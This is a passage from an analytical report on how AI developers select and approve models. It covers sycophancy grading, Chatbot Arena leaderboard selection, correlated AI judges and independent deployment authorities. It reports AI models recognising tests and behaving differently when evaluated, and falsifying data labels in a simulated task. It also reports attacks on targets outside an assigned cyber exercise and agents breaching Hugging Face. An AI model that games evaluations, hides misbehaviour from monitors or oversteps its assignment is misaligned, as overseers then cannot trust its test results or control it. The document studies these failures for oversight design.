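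However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5, so the offline result is weaker evidence if the two scores measure flattery in similar ways. The A/B figures are better evidence because they come from real conversations, but a grader that misses subtle flattery would miss it there too. Outside evaluations also gave some support. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford and the group Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

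In October 2025 OpenAI added test sets for emotional reliance and mental health. By 2026 it was testing these subjects and self-harm in long simulated conversations that adapt to the model's replies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better on all three than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also introduced alignment evaluations that can stop staff from using a new model widely. It did this after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, so it was not simply keeping its 2025 promise.

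Outsiders will find it harder to check whether OpenAI would now block a release based on its testers' impressions, because companies rarely publicise the models they hold back. The commercial pressure that favoured HH continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

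### Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena

Developers can also compare their candidates by asking the public. Chatbot Arena, a website created in 2023, lets anyone type a prompt, shows them answers from two unnamed models and asks which is better. It turns the votes into scores with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model *i* a strength π*ᵢ*:

probability that *i* beats *j* = π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*)

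On the Arena's scale, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of comparisons, leaving out ties.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4. Google had tested 10 between January and March, and Reka, a small startup, had tested one. Developers did not have to publish the scores of versions they dropped. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, so they knew the leaderboard first-hand but also had a stake in the argument.

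The researchers simulated private testing with a family of model versions whose scores averaged 1200. Testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. A summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions, which does not match. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 20 averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a 50-point gain implies a standard deviation of about 27 points. With half that spread, the gain would be about 25 points.

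Singh and colleagues then tried this with real submissions. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The margins of error overlap in both pairs, so chance could explain the differences. But a developer that publishes only the higher score benefits even when the difference is due to chance. Two pairs are enough to show that this can happen, but not how large the gain usually is.

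Developers can also train their models on the kinds of questions that Arena users ask. To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples. They then compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
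|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The extra Arena data more than doubled the win rate on Arena-style prompts but did not improve results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of academic knowledge.

Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in a published response. It said any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It objected that the researchers had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. It estimated that testing 50 versions would add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, enough to raise an even chance of winning to about 51.6%, and that this advantage would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. It pointed out that ArenaHard uses fixed questions and an AI judge, so a gain there is not a gain on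 the Arena. It also argued that a good benchmark *should* help developers find their best model.

Arena has a good case on luck, since new votes correct a lucky score. If a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, Arena also planned to mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. But new votes do not correct a preference that voters share, such as a liking for chatty answers. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison also complained that Arena's first reply had not addressed the main issue, that companies could test dozens of versions, publish the best score and quietly withdraw the rest.

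Meta's own entry shows that a leaderboard model can differ from the released one. In early April 2025, Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, which confused users who did not find it that good. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the reason might be that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". Llama 4 is therefore good evidence that developers fit models to a judge, but weaker evidence that a judge's blind spots reach the public, because users did not get the version that ranked second. Singh and colleagues also had no access to the private scores, so they could not show that Meta had entered its highest-scoring model. The judge was a public leaderboard that did not decide what Meta released, and nothing in the episode suggests that a model was hiding its aims.

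Hidden selection may also matter less than the dispute suggests. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, a separate site that ranks models by their average accuracy on fixed tests. They took 394 pairs of models from different developers that were neighbouring in the ranking, and tested whether the higher-ranked model had a statistically reliable lead. They counted a lead as reliable if it was at least 1.645 times the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, and 391 of the 394 leads failed the test even before allowing for hidden versions.

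Hidden selection could therefore change the conclusion for only three pairs. Yang and Chen tested how large a lead would need to be if the higher-ranked developer had secretly picked the best of 27 versions, the number in the Llama 4 case. In their standard example, the lead must reach about 2.90 standard errors if nothing is known about how similar the versions are, or 2.68 if their scores have a correlation of at least 0.56. The top-ranked model's lead of 2.61 fell short of both. It would have been enough if the hidden versions were more alike, because near-copies offer fewer chances of a lucky score. On a newer edition of the leaderboard, one model's lead of 3.01 standard errors held up under all the main corrections.

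These results weaken the case that private testing distorts rankings, since most neighbouring ranks mean very little anyway. They are less reassuring for a project that has to name one winner, because if its finalists are as close as neighbours on this leaderboard, the top score will mostly reflect luck or a minor bias in the tests. Four finalists might well be further apart than neighbours on a list of hundreds, which would make their ranking more meaningful. But Yang and Chen correct only for sampling error, so their method would not reveal a flaw that the versions share.

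### Models that can tell a test from real use

OpenAI could write a sycophancy test once it knew what to look for. An evaluation is harder to fix if the model recognises that it is being tested, because the model may then behave differently than in real use. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test *evaluation awareness*, and it could affect many of a selector's tests at once.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models records of AI conversations and tasks, and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. A model's score is how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest did best. Anthropic's scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89 and Google's from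 0.76 to 0.87. Four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. All three companies have released newer models since, so current models may well score higher.

All 12 models could recognise tests, so any winner of a contest among them would have had that ability. If recognition keeps improving with each release, a selector that favours the most capable candidate may also be choosing the one best at spotting tests. However, Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked directly, not whether they notice tests unprompted or act on what they notice.

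Some evidence on unprompted awareness comes from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found signs of awareness in Astra's written reasoning in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum setting. For the older GPT-5.5, the rate was 27.7% at the same high setting.

Models show less awareness of being tested when tests are more realistic, but some awareness remains. OpenAI had Astra redo the final step of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, with another model simulating the software tools. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol did in 2.8%. The rate was 0.76% in the original, real work, although a mixture of models had done that work.

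Astra also behaved better than Sol in these tests, possibly because it recognised them as tests. In the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. When OpenAI counted only the tasks where neither model had voiced awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. So voiced awareness does not explain the difference.

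One of Apollo's tests suggests the same. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Even if Astra had voiced awareness of being tested in half of its runs and behaved well in all of those, its rate in the other half would be about 0.34%, roughly a hundredth of Sol's. Awareness that Astra did not write down could hide a bigger problem, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Apollo, which had three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

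Research on whether awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour has had mixed results. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples. Across all the tests, more awareness went with less covert misbehaviour, but this pattern came from differences between the tests. Within a single test, samples with awareness were not consistently more honest, and Apollo withdrew its earlier interpretation that the model behaved well because it knew it was being observed. Experiments that Li and colleagues cite provide stronger evidence that awareness affects behaviour. In these, researchers altered models' internal signals of awareness, which changed the models' behaviour on safety-related tasks.

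Awareness of being tested might also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the whole environment might be simulated. The institute could not yet tell whether Astra attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real. If so, the exercises would be much weaker evidence of danger in real use.

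These measurements show that a selector cannot simply assume that candidates behave the same way in tests and in use, though none shows that a released model has passed a selection by scheming. The measured rate of misbehaviour could be far below the true rate. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tasks it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. Its measured rate would be 5% if it recognised half of the tests, and 0.5% if it recognised 95% of them. Among four such models that differed only in how well they recognised tests, the one that recognised the most tests would tend to get the best safety score.

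## How different must a second evaluation be?

The simplest remedy for a selector's blind spots is to keep one leadership and have more evaluators check the candidates. How much this helps depends on whether the new evaluators miss the same flaws as the old ones. Current AI evaluators share so many mistakes that a panel of nine can give little more information than two independent judges. A second evaluation also helps only if people act on it. The US Navy's tests of its Mark 14 torpedo shared the torpedo's own flaw, while tests that revealed the flaw in the Hubble Space Telescope's mirror were dismissed.

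### The effective number of evaluators

Suppose *J* evaluators each score a candidate, and the leadership takes the average. Each score contains an error with variance σ², a measure of how widely the errors spread. If the errors are independent, the error in the average has a variance of only σ²/*J*. If they have an average correlation of ρ, the variance is larger:

variance of the average error = σ² × (1 + (*J* − 1)ρ) / *J*

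The *effective number* of evaluators is the number of independent ones whose average would be equally accurate:

effective number = *J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)ρ)

If the correlation ρ between evaluators is 0, five evaluators count as five, and if it is 1, they count as one. At 0.6, they count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more evaluators with that correlation barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, or 1.67. A hundred of them count as 1.66. Five evaluators with a correlation of 0.3 would count as 2.3, more than any number of evaluators with a correlation of 0.6.

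### What averaging leaves behind

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) applies this formula when a panel of AI judges scores several candidates and the one with the highest average wins. The candidates are answers to a prompt, but the mathematics would be the same for whole models.

Each score can be split into the candidate's true quality, a fixed offset for how lenient or harsh the judge is, and an error that varies from candidate to candidate. The offsets don't affect the ranking, since they raise or lower every candidate's average equally, but the varying error can change which candidate wins. In the simplest case, this error has two independent parts, a common-mode error that all the judges share and a specific error that belongs to one judge.

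Averaging the judges' scores reduces only the errors specific to each judge. Suppose the common-mode error has a variance of 0.6 and each judge's specific error has a variance of 0.4, so the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6. With five judges, the variance from specific errors falls to 0.4/5, or 0.08, but the common-mode variance stays at 0.6. The total is 0.68, compared with 1 for a single judge.

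The leadership can't detect the remaining error by watching for disagreement, since a common-mode error moves all the judges' scores together and only their specific errors make them disagree. A panel that agrees closely can even be less accurate than one that disagrees more. In this example, the expected disagreement (the variance of the judges' scores around their average) is 0.32. If the same five judges had independent errors, it would be 0.8, but their average would be much more accurate.

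Analyzing the scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If all five judges give a model 8 out of 10, the model may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 6 and all five may have overrated it. The scores are the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that, without further assumptions, the leadership needs an outside reference to detect a common-mode error.

The outside reference can also be wrong. If the leadership measures all five judges against one stronger judge, any error by that judge looks like an error the five have in common. Afrin and Shihab show that two references solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the panel's. Independence is most plausible when the references work differently, for example when one is an exact check of a mathematical answer and the other is a judge from outside the panel.

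They also limit how far the winner's score can exceed its true quality. For *K* candidates,

average overstatement ≤ average offset + √(2*v* log *K*)

where log is the natural logarithm and *v* is the variance of the panel's average error, if the errors follow a normal distribution. With *v* at 0.68 and no offset, the limit is 1.37 for 4 candidates and 2.50 for 100. Replacing the five judges with infinitely many of the same kind would lower the limit for 100 candidates only to 2.35. The limit on lost quality, compared with the best candidate available, is twice as large.

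These are upper limits, so actual overstatement may be much smaller. They assume that very large errors are extremely rare, an assumption that fails in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. When later candidates build on earlier scores, the limits hold only if the judges' errors stay as small on the new candidates as on the old ones, which may not happen once teams have learned what wins.

### Tests on real models

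Afrin and Shihab tested panels of up to four reward models on answers from two small language models. They used another reward model, from a family not on the panel, as the reference. Panels of four, drawn from three model families, were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges.

Adding judges to the panel reduced overstatement more than it improved the choice of answer. With 32 candidate answers per prompt, going from one judge to four cut the winner's overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other, in standardised units. The quality lost by not choosing the best answer fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The tests compared only a few panels, so some of the improvement may come from which judges were added.

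A second test avoided that problem by comparing every possible panel drawn from five judges on school mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. Using five judges instead of one raised the share of problems with a correct winner by 2.8 percentage points (uncertainty range 0.3 to 5.8). The full panel still chose a correct answer on only 10% of the problems, although about 37% had a correct answer among the 32 candidates. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat the plain average at choosing correct answers.

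Finding a good outside reference was also hard. Two reference judges from different families agreed moderately on the mathematics answers, with a correlation of 0.42. On open-ended prompts their correlation was −0.21, so they tended to prefer opposite answers. Selectors measuring honesty or hidden aims have no exact answer key, so their reference judges would probably disagree in the same way.

### How much AI evaluators have in common

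Kim and colleagues, whose study covered more than 350 models, tested how models mark each other's answers. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge that makes the same mistake as a model marks the mistake as correct. They also underrated more accurate models, because a judge that gets a question wrong can mark a correct answer as a mistake. A consolidated project that uses last year's winner to grade this year's candidates could have both problems.

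Using a judge from another company helps, but it is not enough. On the larger of two leaderboards, pairs of models from the same company chose the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and pairs with the same architecture did so about 8 points more often. On the smaller leaderboard, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though the two models have no publicly stated connection.

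Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a statistic that removes the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the chance term adjusts for their accuracy. A similarity of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means complete agreement. The researchers had nine judges mark answers from 39 models. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, though on a multiple-choice version of the test the Llama model had scored 51% and the Qwen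 model 41%.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found the same pattern in simulated trading by seven models, where capability predicted how closely their behaviour matched but sharing a provider did not.

Recent studies have used the effective number to measure whole panels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and instructions to check product data for online shops. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked judges which of two answers was better. The judges included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude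 Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three newer models from different companies.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier and open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

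When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong in about 0.02% of such cases. Only a small part of the panel's shortfall came from some questions being harder for everyone. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Samples of ten human answers counted as only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, but people were still more independent than the models.

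Adding judges may not make a panel more accurate than its best member. The *SynthAVE* panel beat each of its judges, but in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went against it. A selector that averages its evaluators' judgments could lose a correct warning in the same way.

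Choosing judges for their differences works better than adding more of them. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd for accuracy, but they made the panels more diverse and slightly more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found a similar improvement on pairs of answers about safety when they added weaker open models to frontier ones. The mixed panel of 11 was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the three frontier judges. On a more general test, the frontier judges did better, by 93.3% to 91.5%.

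The effective number describes how accurate an average is, but not the chance that every evaluator misses the same flaw. Suppose three fully independent evaluators each miss a flaw half the time. All three then miss it 12.5% of the time. Now suppose instead that there are four equally likely outcomes: only the first evaluator misses it, only the second, only the third, or all three. Each evaluator still misses it half the time, and the correlation between any two is still zero, but all three miss it 25% of the time.

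Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs of models cannot determine how often all the models fail together. In tests, all 67 models failed the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, while their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The result rests on only 17 problems, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The gap still suggests that a project should count how often all its evaluators miss a known flaw, instead of relying on their average correlation.

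All these panels judged ordinary answers, so their correlations may not apply to detecting a scheming model. An evaluator with a different design may also share some blind spots. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models that grade work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends combining AI judges with human review and rule-based checks, and treating unanimity about an unfamiliar case as a possible warning sign.

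### Thirty-three alignment evaluations

A selector could use many different tests instead of many judges. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of 33 alignment evaluations on 13 OpenAI models. The evaluations covered deception, sycophancy, harmful requests and *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in how it is scored. Across all pairs of evaluations, the average correlation between their rankings of the models was 0.107.

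The average correlation between the evaluations is higher than chance would explain. When the researchers shuffled the scores randomly, the average almost always fell between −0.019 and 0.029. A single underlying factor accounted for 28.2% of the variation in the real scores, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% in the shuffled data. The researchers concluded that the evaluations partly measure the same broad tendencies. Some of the correlation came from general ability, and removing its effect lowered the average to 0.063.

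The formula for the effective number of evaluations needs the correlation between their errors. Jagadeesh and colleagues measured the correlation between scores, so it would be wrong to put their 0.107 into the formula and conclude that 33 evaluations are worth about 7.5. Correlated scores don't imply correlated errors, since two perfect tests of honesty would have perfectly correlated scores and no errors.

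A low correlation between scores could mean that the evaluations measure many different kinds of flaw. A model might be honest about facts but cheat on programming tasks, and a selector would want a separate test for each. The correlation could also be low because the scores contain a lot of noise, which hides real connections. If half the variation in every evaluation's scores were noise, a measured correlation of 0.107 would imply a true correlation of about 0.21.

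There is evidence for both explanations. Some evaluations designed to measure the same thing, including two of sycophancy, ranked the models similarly, which would be unlikely if the scores were mostly noise. But two evaluations of reward hacking did not agree closely. They may measure different kinds of cheating, or one or both may be unreliable. With only 13 models, the correlation between two unrelated evaluations typically differs from zero by about 0.29 by chance alone, so a single pair is weak evidence.

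A project could find out whether an evaluation adds useful information by running every evaluation twice on the same models, with new questions the second time. If an evaluation ranks the models similarly both times but differently from the other evaluations, it measures something they don't. If its two rankings barely match, it adds mostly noise.

But even 33 reliable and varied evaluations could share a blind spot. If every model recognised all the tests and behaved better in them, all the scores would rise together and the rankings might not change. Correlations between scores reflect only differences between models, so they would not show that all the scores were too high.

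### The Mark 14 torpedo

A second instrument doesn't help if it has the same error as the first. The US Navy entered the Second World War with a submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, that ran about 11 feet deeper than its setting, so many passed under their targets. The torpedo controlled its depth by measuring water pressure, but its sensor was on the tapering tail, where the flow of water lowered the pressure. The mechanism therefore steered the torpedo deeper, as if it were too shallow.

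The Navy's torpedo station in Newport, Rhode Island, had tested the running depth with a recorder carried inside the torpedo. Like the torpedo's depth control, the recorder relied on water pressure, and it had much the same error. Its records showed torpedoes running at the right depth, and more tests with the same recorder would have given the same wrong result.

When submarine captains reported misses, the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for torpedoes, tended to blame the crews. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines based in Western Australia, had a crew fire torpedoes through a fishing net. According to Clay Blair's history *Silent Victory* (1975), two torpedoes set to run at 10 feet made holes at 25 and 18 feet, and one set to run at the surface made a hole at 11 feet. They had run 8 to 15 feet deeper than set.

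The net was crude, and three shots gave quite different errors. But it recorded where a torpedo had gone without measuring pressure, so it could not repeat the recorder's mistake. The Bureau objected to how Lockwood's crew had prepared the torpedoes. Lockwood repeated the test in July with similar results, and by August the Bureau had run new tests of its own and accepted that the torpedo ran about 10 feet too deep.

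The depth error had also helped hide faults in the torpedo's exploders, which the Navy did not fully correct until late 1943. Fixing one blind spot in an AI project may likewise expose others.

For an AI selector, a second set of written test scenarios graded by a similar model would be the equivalent of Newport's recorder. Evidence from a candidate's real work, such as records of what it did to files and accounts during a limited trial, would be closer to the net. A scheming model could still behave well during the trial if it expected someone to inspect the records, so this evidence would not be completely independent either.

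### The Hubble mirror

The makers of the Hubble Space Telescope had instruments that showed an error in the shape of its main mirror, but they discounted the readings. Perkin-Elmer finished polishing the mirror in 1981. Engineers measured its shape with a *null corrector*, an optical device that produces a regular pattern of light if the mirror is right. They had assembled the device with one lens about 1.3 millimetres out of place, so they polished the mirror very precisely to the wrong shape, leaving its outer edge about two thousandths of a millimetre too low. NASA launched the telescope in April 1990 and discovered two months later that it could not focus properly.

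A NASA board led by Lew Allen, a retired Air Force general, published its investigation that November. It found that two other instruments had given warnings. One was a simpler null corrector, which used lenses where the main one relied mostly on mirrors. The other was a device for checking the main corrector. Perkin-Elmer's staff blamed both warnings on flaws in these instruments because they believed the main corrector was more accurate.

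The staff had reason to trust the main corrector because its design was more precise, and trusting it would have been sensible if the readings had differed only slightly. But a precise instrument can still be assembled incorrectly, and the error in the mirror was large enough for the less precise corrector to show. The staff needed to explain the difference before dismissing it. NASA had also accepted a plan that relied on the main corrector alone for the mirror's final shape.

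Perkin-Elmer had even hired Kodak to make a backup mirror, which Kodak polished by more traditional methods and tested with its own equipment. The backup did not depend on the misassembled corrector, but having it did not correct the mirror that flew. Measuring Perkin-Elmer's mirror with Kodak's instruments would probably have exposed the error. Kodak and another company, Itek, had earlier bid jointly for the main mirror, proposing to check each other's work, but they lost the contract.

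The leadership of a consolidated AI project could similarly run all the losing teams' tests on the winning model. This would take little extra work, because each team would already have developed tests while building its own model. The losing teams would have a motive to look for faults in the winner, but also to exaggerate them. Their tests would share some blind spots with the selector's, since the teams would use much of the same data and software.

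### When the tests disagree

The leadership also needs to set a rule in advance for what to do if a second test contradicts the first. Otherwise it can explain away an unwelcome result, as Perkin-Elmer's staff did, and as OpenAI did when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts.

The earlier example of 100 candidates (10 aligned, 80 with a visible flaw and 10 with a hidden one) shows how much the rule matters. The original test catches most visible flaws but not the hidden ones. Suppose a different test has the opposite strengths. Like the original, it passes 90% of aligned candidates, but it also passes 90% of those with a visible flaw and only 10% of those with a hidden one. Suppose also that the results of separate tests are independent for each kind of candidate.

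| Tests and rule | Share of candidates that pass | Chance that one that passes is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Original test once | 26% | 34.6% |
| Original test three times, must pass all | 14.7% | 49.7% |
| Original test twice and different test once, must pass all | 8.8% | 82.7% |
| Original test twice and different test once, must pass two of three | 31.8% | 30.6% |

Replacing one repetition of the original test with the different test raises the chance of an aligned winner from 49.7% to 82.7%. But if a candidate needs to pass only two of the three tests, the chance is 30.6%, lower than with the original test alone. Most candidates with a hidden flaw pass the original test twice, so they qualify even if they fail the only test that detects the flaw.

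The strict rule rejects 27% of the aligned candidates and nearly all the others. With four independent teams, the chance that at least one candidate passes falls from 70% under the original test to 31% under the strict rule. The leadership would have nothing it could release under its own rule more than two-thirds of the time, and if it alone controlled the rule, it could change it.

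## Would a separate deployment authority help?

A *separate deployment authority*, a body outside the selector's chain of command, would decide instead of the leadership whether the project may release the winning model. How much this helps depends on the authority's powers and what it can find out for itself.

### Advising, vetoing and choosing

If a deployment authority can only advise, the leadership still decides whether to release the winning model. The advice has some force, because a leadership that ignores a written warning will have to explain itself if the model does harm. But OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o even though its expert testers had doubts about it.

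A deployment authority with only a veto can block the winning model but can't choose a replacement. After a veto, the project must repair the model, submit another one or release nothing. The project's leadership still decides what to submit next, and it might submit a runner-up with the same flaw.

An authority with the power to choose can turn down the winner and release a different candidate. Suppose four candidates have all passed the original test in the earlier example, and the authority runs the different test, which catches most hidden flaws but few visible ones. The winner passes that second test 62% of the time, so an authority with only a veto would leave the project without a model in 38% of cases. If it could test all four candidates, and their flaws were independent, at least one would pass 98% of the time. With or without the power to choose, a released model would have a 50%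 chance of being aligned. The power to choose therefore doesn't make the released model safer, but it usually lets the authority refuse a candidate and still release a model. This matters because an authority will face enormous pressure to approve if every refusal leaves the project with nothing.

A deployment authority that ranks the candidates by its own tests becomes a new selector, with its own blind spots. A project could limit this by letting the authority choose only among candidates that the original selector also considers fit for release.

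### A veto over the same evidence

In the simplest version, the selector sends the winning model's test report to a separate deployment authority, which approves or refuses deployment. This extra approval does almost nothing to correct the selector's blind spots.

Of the 26 candidates that pass the original test, 9 are aligned, 8 have a visible flaw and 9 have a hidden one. By definition, the hidden flaw leaves no trace in the report, so aligned candidates and those with a hidden flaw produce the same range of results. Any rule that uses only the report must then satisfy:

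probability of approval if aligned = probability of approval if the flaw is hidden

A strict authority could reject all 8 candidates with a visible flaw, but it would then face the same 50% limit as the selector.

An authority that sees only the winner is worse off still, because it misses what the losing candidates' results reveal about the winner.

A separate deployment authority is still useful against a different failure, in which leaders explain away evidence of a flaw, as Perkin-Elmer's staff did with the Hubble mirror. An outsider with no stake in the schedule might have asked for a better explanation.

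### What the authority would need

Five requirements follow from this, none of which is much use without the others.

1. *Its own tests.* People who did not write the selector's tests should design them, preferably using a different kind of evidence, and the competing teams should not be able to practise on them.
2. *Access to the losing candidates.* The authority needs the other models, their test results and the people who built them. A rival team may know about a flaw that it reported to the selector without success.
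3. *Its own staff and budget.* Testing a frontier model takes specialists and a lot of computing power. If the project lends both, it can withdraw them when the tests become awkward.
4. *Protection from dismissal.* Members need fixed terms that the project's leaders can't cut short because of an unwelcome decision.
5. *A refusal that holds.* The leadership must not be able to overrule it, or get round it by calling a release a trial. The refusal also has to cover use inside the project, where a misaligned model could do damage before any member of the public sees it.

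Even an authority with all five would depend on the project for information. It would receive the models, training records and incident logs from the people whose work it judges, and it couldn't ask for a record it didn't know existed.

### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates the recommendation from the decision. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and safeguards for each model the framework covers, then recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The framework states that leadership can decide without the group's participation. The group can therefore only advise, and it has little protection if its advice is unwelcome.

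Besides reading a report, the group can seek independent opinions and ask for a "deep dive", which may include experts attacking the model or tests by outside organisations. But the framework tracks only three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The flattering version of GPT-4o would not have triggered a warning in any of them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, refers to the same decision rules and leaves outside expert input optional.

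The board of directors has more power. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, which is close to a binding veto. But as the framework describes it, the committee relies on information and reports from leadership and has no testers of its own.

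Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what it could do. A committee that relied on the same estimate would have had no reason to object. OpenAI then made the monitoring compulsory when it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning. The monitoring requires about 20% more computing. OpenAI also said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the rules on who decides on deployment may change.

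OpenAI's internal process can slow the company down. OpenAI paused work on Astra in August 2026 over the model's hacking ability, and its *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that Astra was the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. But OpenAI's tests looked for this danger and found it, so the pause is little evidence of how the process would handle a danger that the tests miss.

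In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improvement all report to the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Both sides agree that different senior people are responsible for different subjects.

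The Next Web gives reasons for and against placing risk specialists with engineers instead of in a central team. A central team's warnings can be filed and forgotten, while specialists who sit with the engineers can act on what they find. But when nobody has an overview of the risks, it is harder to establish afterwards who should have spoken up. This debate is secondary to the question of a separate deployment authority, because under either arrangement the risk staff answer to the leadership that wants to release the model.

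By November OpenAI was describing a more formal process in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out safeguards for three stages (research, use by staff, and public release) and requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The company is also working towards *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In aviation and nuclear power the developer has to make such a case, so doubt counts against release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls them an aspiration and admits that making them as rigorous for AI as in those industries is difficult. Safety cases also depend on reviewers finding their flaws. If the reviewers share a blind spot with the people who wrote the case, they will miss the flaws it hides, however well organised the case is.

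### Outside assessors on the inside

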